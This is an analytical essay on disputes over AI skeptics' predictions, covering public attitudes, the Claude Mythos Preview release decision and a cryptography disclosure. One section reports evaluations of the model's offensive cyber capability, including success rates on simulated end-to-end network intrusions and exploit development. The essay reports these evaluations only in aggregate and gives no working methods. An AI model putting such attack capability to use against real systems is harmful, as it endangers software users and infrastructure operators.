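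Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, answered that hardly anyone thinks language models can do nothing. He objected that they make sudden, unpredictable errors, so people have to check their work, and that Mounk treated forecasts as facts. He recalled that very clever people had expected the Human Genome Project to transform medicine, and he called the results underwhelming. He also mentioned that ChatGPT had recently lost at chess to a video game console from 1978. DeBoer doesn't draw the connection, but that defeat is hard to reconcile with Mounk's statement that chatbots "vastly outperform" Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

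### Whether the left is losing the argument

Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Merchant points out that Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them, and that the public supported them. Local coalitions have opposed new data centres, often successfully. Bills to restrain AI in New York, Colorado and California have won majority support, and Americans regularly tell pollsters that they are more worried than enthusiastic about AI. Merchant credits left-liberal criticism with much of this, though he adds that AI executives also contributed by announcing that they intend to automate everyone's job.

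This is good evidence that the left has been active, but weaker evidence that doubting AI's abilities did the left no harm. The writers went on strike because they thought studios might replace them with AI. Opponents of a data centre may object to its use of electricity and water without having any opinion about what its computers can do. Majority support for a bill also doesn't mean that it will become law or be enforced.

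Merchant doesn't deny that AI is useful. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a July 2026 interview, he accepts that it can write code, although people still need to check it. He doubts that it helps to separate critics who call AI useless from critics who call it powerful, because managers are using it either way. He says people should ask what they want machines to do, "whether or not AI can or cannot perform these tasks". His host, Jon Bateman, replies that a lot depends on how powerful AI is. If companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology then fails, Bateman says, the problem might end on its own fairly quickly.

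The Luddites, as Merchant describes them, are hard to reconcile with the view that doubt makes people passive. They objected to the wide frame, which let less skilled workers produce stockings quickly by stitching two pieces of cloth together. The seam made the stockings fall apart sooner. The Luddites thought the stockings were poorly made, and they responded by smashing the machines.

Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, sides mostly with Kagan-Kans, although she finds Merchant persuasive. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that works for AI rules in California, on the assumption that AI will have profound effects. She acknowledges that many of her colleagues in the field think the technology is overblown. She argues that whether they are right "doesn’t really matter. At least not politically", because AI is already changing society.

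Bracy worries about persuasion. Parents fear for their children's attention and workers fear losing the dignity of a good job, and she thinks the right speaks to these fears while the left offers "governance frameworks and economic theories". In her view, a movement that has said the technology isn't important can't tell these people a convincing story about it, so doubt makes activists who want rules less able to win them. This is more plausible than the claim that doubters want nothing done. Her evidence is her own experience, including a meeting in New Orleans where religious leaders and bereaved parents moved her as her usual policy discussions had not. But she also says that the movement is held back by a shortage of money and the left's fondness for abstractions, neither of which comes from thinking that AI is weak.

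### Evidence that doubt reduces the demand for rules

Newton, Kagan-Kans and Mounk all rely on the claim that doubting what AI can do makes people want less done about it. Testing this requires comparing doubters with believers. Finding that 70% of doubters want strict rules would fit the claim if 90% of believers want them, but count against it if only 50% do. Even a difference between the groups might come from something else, such as party loyalty, so the best test would change people's opinion of AI's abilities and see whether their support for rules changed too. Newton, Kagan-Kans and Mounk do neither. Their evidence is mainly quotations they chose, and many of the people they quote want AI restrained.

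The *n+1* editorial is the clearest example. Kagan-Kans quotes its prediction that the AI bubble will burst and progress will stall, and calls it a "stirring call to non-action". In the full text, which Truthdig reprints as *Large Language Muddle*, the next sentence begins "But until it does", and the editors then call for "blunt-force militancy". They want magazines to refuse AI-written work and teachers to consider returning to paper exams. They also hope that workers in publishing and universities will organise for protections like those the Writers Guild of America won from the studios in 2023. Kagan-Kans could fairly have said that the editors mostly address writers and teachers rather than legislators, and that they fear AI's use in war and in setting rents and drivers' pay "may already be too entrenched to stop". But their resignation about those uses comes from believing the industry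 is powerful and has little to do with doubts about what AI can do.

Kagan-Kans also quotes Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" but doesn't tell readers to stop worrying about it. Doctorow had celebrated the Guild's victory in Pluralistic's *How the Writers Guild sunk AI's ship*, arguing that nobody will buy AI for a business if they can't fire workers. James Gleick, who reviewed Bender and Hanna's book for *The New York Review of Books*, doesn't tell readers to stop worrying either. In the version of the review on his website, *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, he calls chatbots "prediction machines" and observes that they are spreading fear among creative workers.

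Quotations can mislead about the other side too. Kagan-Kans thinks conservative magazines understand AI better, and one of his examples is a sentence from *American Affairs* about AI as a "force multiplier" for intelligence. In February 2026 the same journal published *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, an article on whether the boom in AI investment is a misallocation of capital.

Some of Kagan-Kans's own facts count against the causal claim. He says that politicians left of centre take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do, and mentions Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress on a platform of AI regulation. If the intellectuals' doubt weakens the demand for rules, it has not had much effect on these politicians. He also reports that 44% of Republican political consultants use AI every day at work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. That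 gap may matter in elections, but using AI every day doesn't show that a person wants it regulated.

Believing in AI's power doesn't reliably lead to action either. Kagan-Kans complains that some people who influence the Trump administration take AI seriously and still make alarmingly unwise policy. Marc Andreessen expects a great deal from AI and wants fewer obstacles to it. Mounk is convinced that AI is underhyped, but admits that he finds it hard to act on this belief and that most articles in his magazine, Persuasion, don't mention AI.

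Doubting AI's capability does lead people to neglect harms that would require a very capable system. Yann LeCun, whose calm about extinction follows from his doubts, is a better example than Marcus or Doctorow. Marcus points out that other skeptics criticise LeCun for this. Kagan-Kans lists questions that he believes almost nobody on the left is working on, such as how to design a basic income if AI takes most jobs, or a treaty to slow a race to superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to stall has little reason to work on either. So doubt probably changes which rules people ask for, but the essays give much less reason to think it changes how many they ask for.

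### How the doubts have fared

The prediction that AI progress would stall has failed. Newport raised the possibility in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. The *n+1* editors predicted a stall outright soon afterwards. Between that autumn and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.

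Doubts about AI's mathematical ability have held up no better. In December 2024 Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among several weaknesses of language models and wrote that none of them had been "remotely robustly solved". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He found it with the company's model Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).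 A model that can do this may still fail on some easy problems, so one could still argue that mathematical reasoning has not been "robustly" solved, but Marcus's list gave readers in 2024 little reason to expect such a proof within two years.

Marcus was closer to right about how progress would come. He told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something besides more data and computing power. By the time Kagan-Kans wrote, companies had done that by training models to work through problems step by step and rewarding good answers. But Marcus had also often speculated that progress would slow for about five years, and it didn't. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* he admits to an earlier mistake of the same kind, saying that computers mastered Winograd schemas, puzzles in which you need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, sooner than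 he had imagined.

The claim that language models can't reason is harder to test. deBoer cited ChatGPT's defeat at chess as proof, but he also wrote, "It doesn’t matter what LLMs can do", because he thinks the way they work rules out reasoning. If performance doesn't matter, neither the chess game nor the Riemann proof is evidence for or against his claim. Such a claim also doesn't help predict what the next model will be able to do, which employers and legislators need to know.

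Doubts about reliability have held up better. The AI medical scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 still described physical examinations that had never happened. This supports deBoer's view that people need to check AI's work, but it doesn't support his 2025 claim that invention gets worse as models grow more powerful. Marcus warned in 2016 that driverless cars would keep meeting unusual situations they couldn't handle, and ten years later California took Waymo's cars off its freeways because they kept entering construction zones. But he would have been wrong to conclude that such cars must be more dangerous than human drivers.

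Doubts about quick profits also have some support. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had raised or lowered their operating profit. That share had not grown, even though the best systems had become much more capable. But the figure fits Mounk's view about as well as it fits his opponents', because he had argued that large gains come slowly while companies reorganise to use a new technology. A doubter who took the flat share as a sign that AI can't do the work would also have to explain the freelance projects.

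The believers' predictions also have a mixed record. Radiologists are still working long after Hinton's five-year prediction expired, and Karpf recalls promises that companies would soon solve hallucinations. Newport quotes Dario Amodei's warning that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a period that still has several years left.

### What the mistakes cost the critics' proposals

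Whether a critic's mistake about AI's abilities damages a proposal depends on whether the proposal assumed that the doubt was correct.

| Critic | Doubt | Proposal | Effect of more capable AI on the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2024 | Gains from enlarging language models are shrinking | A dedicated regulator and a global treaty | More urgent |
| Karpf, 2024 | Generative AI can't replace a radiologist or a lawyer | Hard questions about sellers' claims before institutions rely on them | Still useful, though more products would pass |
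| *n+1* editors, 2025 | Progress will stall | Union contracts that limit the use of AI | More valuable to workers, and probably harder to win |
| *n+1* editors, 2025 | AI's prose is recognisably poor | Editors and teachers who can detect it by reading closely | Less likely to work |

The Writers Guild's contract shows that some proposals don't depend on doubting what AI can do. According to Truthdig's summary, studios can't replace writers with AI or force them to use it, and must pay standard rates to writers who choose to. If AI came to write very good scripts, writers would need the contract more, because studios would gain more from replacing them. A union that had argued only that AI scripts are bad would then have a weaker case at the next negotiation than one that had argued about pay and control.

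Detecting AI prose by ear works only while that prose stays worse than a good writer's. The *n+1* editors seem to have known this, since they warned that detection would get harder until the systems stopped improving, which they wrongly expected to happen soon. Their mistake hasn't hurt schools that went back to supervised, handwritten essays, but a magazine that relies on its editors' ears may already be publishing work it meant to refuse.

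A forecast that underestimates the pace of progress can also delay action. A government that planned around Marcus's five-year slowdown could have put off a ten-year treaty negotiation until the forecast had plainly failed, and would by now have lost two years. Marcus had told governments not to wait, so the fault would not be entirely his, but a reader who remembered only the forecast could easily have made this mistake. Skeptics who want early action could reduce this danger by stating the chance that they are wrong alongside the forecast, as Marcus did with his 5%.

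Failed predictions may also make people less willing to listen to a critic's other ideas. None of these essays measures that effect, and the little evidence they contain is mixed. Bracy thinks dismissing AI has become a liability for the left. But Newton still agreed with Marcus that AI needs a regulator, despite thinking Marcus was badly wrong about what AI could do.

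## Claude Mythos Preview: one claim about both ability and danger

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but refused to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the "large increase in capabilities" as its reason in the model's technical report, which Trent (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Mythos*. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, got access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

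Anthropic's announcement both promoted the model's abilities and warned that they were dangerous. If the model couldn't do what Anthropic said, there was little to fear from releasing it. Some critics doubted the claimed abilities, some accepted them but thought the danger smaller than Anthropic suggested, and some suspected that the company mainly wanted attention and investment.

The boast covered two abilities, both of which an attacker needs. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes *vulnerability discovery*, which means finding a weakness in a program, from *exploit development*, which means working out how to use a known weakness to make the program do something it shouldn't.

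### The GPT-2 precedent

Skeptics had heard a similar claim in 2019, when OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI's research director at the time, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released the model later that year, and far more powerful ones have followed without catastrophe, as *The Economist* recalled in *Mythical monster* (2026).

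The GPT-2 precedent is a fair reason to be wary of Amodei's sense of danger, but it doesn't help much in judging what Mythos could do, because few people doubted that GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI's mistake, if it made one, was about how people would use them. GPT-2 was also so much weaker than the models of 2026 that its harmlessness is weak evidence that they are harmless.

### What the doubters asked

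Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, asked the most useful questions. Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), Khlaaf wanted to know three things:

1. How often did the model report a flaw that wasn't there (a *false positive*)?
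2. How did it compare with existing security tools?
3. How much work did people have to do to check its findings?

Anthropic had published little that would help. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim of "thousands" rested on 198 manual reviews. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, added that the human reviewers had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of those cases. That was impressive, but it didn't show how many false alarms the model had raised in total.

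Khlaaf also suggested that Anthropic's vague wording might be meant to attract investment. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that secrecy helped Anthropic's "safety first" image and kept experts from checking its claims.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. This was a sensible rule in April, provided that discounting a claim means ignoring it rather than assuming the opposite, since a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. But Newport also estimated that Mythos might be little more than Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a few benchmarks.

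Newport's evidence for this was weak. He called a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark solid incremental progress, but it cut the failure rate by about half. He also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models found the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. A reader commented on the article that Newport had counted this experiment twice. The reader also quoted a caveat from Aisle, the company that ran the experiment, that it had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. A real search starts with the whole program and no hints.

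### The AI Security Institute's tests

Khlaaf had complained that Anthropic had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had early access. It published its results about a week after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In one set of AISI's tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from the first survey of the network to complete control of it, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,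 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The test conditions were easy. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, it lacked common security tools, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. But earlier models had taken the same test and never finished it, so the result is still good evidence of an advance.

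A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never completed it.

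These results made it hard to claim that the model's abilities were invented. They left Khlaaf's three questions unanswered, because AISI had measured how well the model attacks a practice network, not how reliably it finds flaws in ordinary software.

### False alarms

Anthropic gave a first answer to the question about false positives on 22 May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the open-source software flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity, and had judged 90.6% of them real. By November the figure was 94.2% of 6,376 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), which compares the company's figures with its critics' versions, notes that the reviewed findings are only about 17% of the 37,966 total. The November figure also counts as valid any flaw that somebody else had already reported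 or that the software's maintainers chose not to fix.

By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected most of the Anthropic reports they assessed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they had published 34 of the reports by November. Of the 25 they had assessed, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six (24%), all low in severity. They had yet to assess the other nine.

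Both rates can be correct. As an invented example, suppose a scanner raises ten false alarms in every project. If a neglected project has 90 real flaws and the scanner finds them all, 90% of its reports will be valid. If earlier searches have left only three flaws in a project, 23% of the reports will be valid. Epoch AI describes curl as one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. At some maintainers' request, Anthropic had also begun sending them reports that no person had checked, so the reports that reach a project may be worse than those behind the 94% figure.

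False positives also matter less to attackers than to defenders. A maintainer has to read every report because any of them might be real, while an attacker can keep trying findings and needs only one that works. A high false positive rate would have made Mythos a worse product but not much safer to release.

### Comparison with other tools

Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in AI models, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Schneier and Lie cite Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos was given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and produced 181 working attacks, while the company's previous flagship model produced two. Newport reports a security researcher's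 objection that the Firefox attack required some common protections to be switched off. This makes the number a poor measure of the danger to ordinary users, but it doesn't explain the gap between the models.

It is much less clear that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on them. At curl, which had already used several AI scanners, Mythos initially reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had.

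Epoch AI's benchmarks compare AI models with one another, but Khlaaf also asked about the automated tools that security teams used before. Answering her fully would take a trial in which Mythos and those tools search the same programs on the same budget.

### Human review

The third answer is that people had to do a great deal of checking. Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck, and more than 31,000 findings were still unchecked in November. Volunteer maintainers also took on more of the checking. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets them request a search and sort through the results themselves. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the company had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

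The model's own severity ratings can't replace this work. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's May report includes the number of findings that people reviewed but not the hours they spent, so the review time needed per confirmed flaw remains unknown.

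| Khlaaf's question | Bearing on ability | Bearing on harm | Bearing on motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | Strong: most of the reviewed findings were real | Weak: attackers can tolerate false alarms | Some: a total rate would not have helped attackers, so Anthropic could have published one sooner |
| Comparison with other tools | Strong for exploiting flaws, unsettled for finding them | Strong: withholding a model matters only if attackers have nothing as good | Weak: a company may advertise a real lead |
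| Human review | Moderate: the model finds flaws faster than people can confirm them | Moderate: checking delays repairs | Weak: slow checking is an innocent reason for publishing late |

### Repairs and attacks

A flaw does no harm once everyone has installed a fix, so critics have closely watched the number of fixes. Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed by 2 November, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck called the gap between discovering flaws and fixing them damning.

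Anthropic's dashboard also contains a more favourable count. Cornelißen found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic's report. Garrity's September article gives 421 for the same measure, so about 208 fixes had appeared in two months, rather than 15. Still, 629 is only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers. These figures also leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

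Slow repairs are weak evidence against the model's ability. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. If anything, slow repairs support the warning, because someone else with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are fixed.

VulnCheck has a better argument about danger. Of the 442 publicly recorded vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic, attackers had exploited only two. But defenders found these flaws and had a chance to fix them before they became public, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. We would therefore expect few attacks whether the model was dangerous and the precaution worked, or the model was never very dangerous.

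Those 442 vulnerabilities are about 0.5% of the 93,450 that VulnCheck counted as published in 2026 by 9 November. Such a small share is evidence against the idea that one model has transformed software security, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because about four-fifths of Anthropic's findings were still not public at the start of November.

Attackers were also doing well before Mythos. In Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said that criminals had become very good without AI and could carry out a ransomware attack in under an hour. If finding flaws was never what held them back, a model that finds more of them adds less harm than one would expect from its test scores. The NCSC is more worried about the future. Its *Cyber chief* warned in November that Britain would face AI-powered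 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic added safeguards and put Mythos on general sale about two months after the announcement. He noted that the company's valuation had risen sharply after the original warning, and he plainly thought the danger had been convenient. Yet Anthropic had written in May that it would release such models once it had stronger safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* mentions another suspicion, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Any of these three explanations would lead to a limited release followed by a general one, so we can't tell from the sequence of events which is right.

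Several people in the security business thought Anthropic had more than one motive. Tal Kollender, the founder of a security company, told Mashable that the announcement was "brilliant corporate theater" but also that Mythos automated the discovery of flaws on an unprecedented scale. Howie Xu, an executive at another security company, called the announcement both responsible and self-serving, without meaning it as a criticism. Security companies also profit from fear of hacking, so their views on the danger need the same checking as Anthropic's.

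Marcus had already argued in April that governments need not work out the motive before acting. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic said, but he wanted government oversight "whether Mythos is as scary as it sounds or not", because otherwise each company's chief executive decides whether to release such a model. Schneier and Lie praised Anthropic's restraint but also objected to a private company deciding whose infrastructure to protect first. They asked for independent audits and for companies to publish overall performance figures. Such rules can be applied before anyone knows how good Mythos is, and they would have produced an answer to Khlaaf's first question. A rule that forbids the release of models above some level of ability can't be applied without that answer.

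### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic made another claim that outsiders could not check. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government before the announcement.

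This time officials confirmed the discovery before the companies announced it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the next day that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Whitehouse would not say who had made it. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. The companies later said in their statement that their findings were the ones the US government had meant.

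This comes close to the independent verification that Newport's rule requires. The NCSC has no AI model to sell, and vouching for a false discovery would embarrass it. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that the weaknesses are real, even without seeing the method. But the public can't judge how much the researchers contributed, or how much time and money an attack would take.

The statement was much calmer than the Mythos announcement. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The calm tone is only weak evidence that the companies wanted to do more than frighten people, because both had consulted the government closely about what to disclose.

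Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat, and he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. But organisations that accepted the same finding chose different timetables. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their deadline forward to the first half of 2027. The NCSC left its timetable unchanged, so the deadline for Britain's highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

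## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Most people have some idea of what AI can do and whether anyone should use it for a given job, even though few read benchmark reports and the public can't inspect classified findings. Surveys and experiments are better evidence of how closely those two opinions are related than the quotations that Newton and Kagan-Kans collected.

### Jobs for a better and cheaper machine

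Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about letting AI take over whole occupations. Each participant rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They rated each occupation twice, first considering the AI of the day and then an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

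Friis and Riley use the two ratings to distinguish two kinds of opposition. *Performance-based resistance* comes from doubts about a system's accuracy, reliability, speed or cost, and it fades if the system gets good enough. Someone with this kind of resistance would let a machine keep files once it could do so reliably. *Principle-based resistance* remains however well the system performs, as with someone who would never let a machine conduct a funeral.

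The rise from 30% to 58% is good evidence that people consider what AI can do when they judge whether its use is acceptable. Like Raji and colleagues, many of them seem to want to know first whether the technology works.

Friis and Riley measured objections of principle on a moral repugnance scale from 1 to 7. The scale records how far people think that using AI for something is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits, and it draws on ideas about human dignity, betrayal and acts that nothing could justify. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints their abstract, lists some of the scores. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), and administrative law judges and similar officials (5.62). File clerks scored lowest at 2.17. Half a century earlier, Weizenbaum's two main examples of work that computers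 should not do were psychotherapy and judging, and many Americans appear to share his intuition.

About 12% of the occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them repugnant. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from concerns about performance, but their percentages support only a weaker claim.

| Support for automating the occupation | Share of all occupations | Share of those without support at first |
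|---|---|---|
| Already there with current AI | 30% | – |
| Gained once AI was better and cheaper | 28% | 40% |
| Still lacking, though not because of strong repugnance | 30% | 43% |
| Ruled out as repugnant | 12% | 17% |

So a better and cheaper AI gained support in 40% of the occupations that had lacked it. Support may also have risen in the third group, but not far enough to count as support, in which case performance matters there too.

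The third group is puzzling. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Shanghai university's web article about the study, gives bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators as examples of jobs that people hesitated to hand over even to the better AI. Hardly anyone can think that machine-made bread offends human dignity, but people may want bakers to keep their jobs, or wonder whom they could blame for a reactor accident. These concerns about deployment fit neither of Friis and Riley's categories, and the worry about bakers' jobs should grow as AI gets better and cheaper.

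The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper than the real one, so someone who accepted automated switchboards only in the second round may have cared mainly about the saving. Asking about an AI that was better but cost the same would show how much the belief in ability matters by itself.

A high repugnance score may also reflect doubt about ability. A churchgoer asked to imagine an AI that outperforms a priest may think the idea makes no sense, because being human is part of doing the job well. Kuipers took roughly this view in 1976 when he called computer psychiatrists unsuitable on technical rather than moral grounds. We can't tell from a score of 5.91 whether people share his view or Weizenbaum's moral objection.

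*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures opposition on principle with three statements. Participants say how far they agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. According to the paper, these statements are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on results, which would require questions that vary the weapon's performance, its legality or the number of civilians it harms. Friis and Riley did vary performance. Asking the same people both kinds of question about the same use would separate principle from doubt better than either kind alone.

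Even people who object to an AI because they doubt its performance may not be persuaded by evidence that it performs well. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon ran four experiments on AI that rates people's moral character. The better people expected the ratings to be, the more acceptable they found them. But as the title suggests, people expect less of the ratings because they see themselves as special. Someone who believes their own character is too unusual for a machine to judge can dismiss an accuracy figure based on other people.

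Riley warns that the answers are hypothetical, and says in SUFE's article that people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". The survey never asked whether participants would accept the automation of their own occupations, and a cashier who is happy to see file clerks replaced may object to replacing cashiers. Using AI to help workers is much less controversial. Support for it was about 94% with current AI and nearly 96% with the better version, so better performance had little room to increase it.

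The ranking of particular jobs is less reliable than the totals. The survey collected 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations, or about 25 for each. If exactly half the country supported automating a job, a sample of 25 people could easily show 35% or 65% support. Clergy and childcare workers are clearly far from file clerks in the ranking, but the samples are too small to establish whether clergy or childcare workers came first.

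### Expecting something and liking it

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or bring about in the next ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each of 1,100 German adults rated 15 of the statements, chosen at random. They said whether they expected the thing to happen (*expectancy*), how risky and how useful it seemed, and whether they felt positive or negative about it overall (*valence*).

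People thought the most likely developments were that AI would drive cars independently, that criminals would misuse it, and that it would learn faster than humans. They thought it least likely that AI would help people have better relationships. In general, they expected most of the developments to happen and disliked them.

Brauner and colleagues first averaged the answers to each of the 71 statements and compared the averages. How likely Germans thought a development was had almost no relationship to whether they would welcome it. The correlation between expectancy and valence was 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between expectancy and risk was 0.15. Risk and valence had a correlation of −0.80, so people generally viewed developments more negatively the riskier they considered them. Risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of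 the variation in valence.

The units in that comparison are statements, not people. Suppose Anna rates every statement one point more likely and one point riskier than Ben does. Between these two people, higher expectancy goes with higher risk. But Anna's higher ratings raise every statement's average by the same amount, so they don't change the correlation across statements. That correlation could be zero even if everyone who expected a lot from AI also considered it very risky.

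Brauner and colleagues also averaged each person's answers and compared people, which comes closer to showing whether believers in AI worry more than doubters.

| Pair of ratings | Correlation across 71 statements | Correlation across 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy and risk | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Expectancy and benefit | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Expectancy and valence | 0.05 (not significant) | not significant |
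| Risk and benefit | −0.52 | −0.64 |
| Risk and valence | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Benefit and valence | 0.90 | 0.87 |

People who expected more from AI saw slightly more risk in it and slightly more benefit, and were no more or less positive about it overall. The link with risk is weak. A correlation of 0.21 means that expectations account for less than 5% of the differences between people in perceived risk. Some people with high expectations seem to be worried about AI, like Hinton, and others optimistic, like Andreessen.

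The word "unrelated" is also a little too strong for the first column. With only 71 statements, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.09 to 0.37.

A more serious problem is that expectancy isn't quite a belief about capability. Someone can be sure that criminals will misuse AI and still think the technology is weak, because a crude fake voice is enough to cheat a frightened grandparent. Other statements, such as the one about driving cars, are much closer to claims about capability. A stronger test would use only statements like these and ask separately what AI will be able to do and what people will do with it.

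### Forecasts that change few minds

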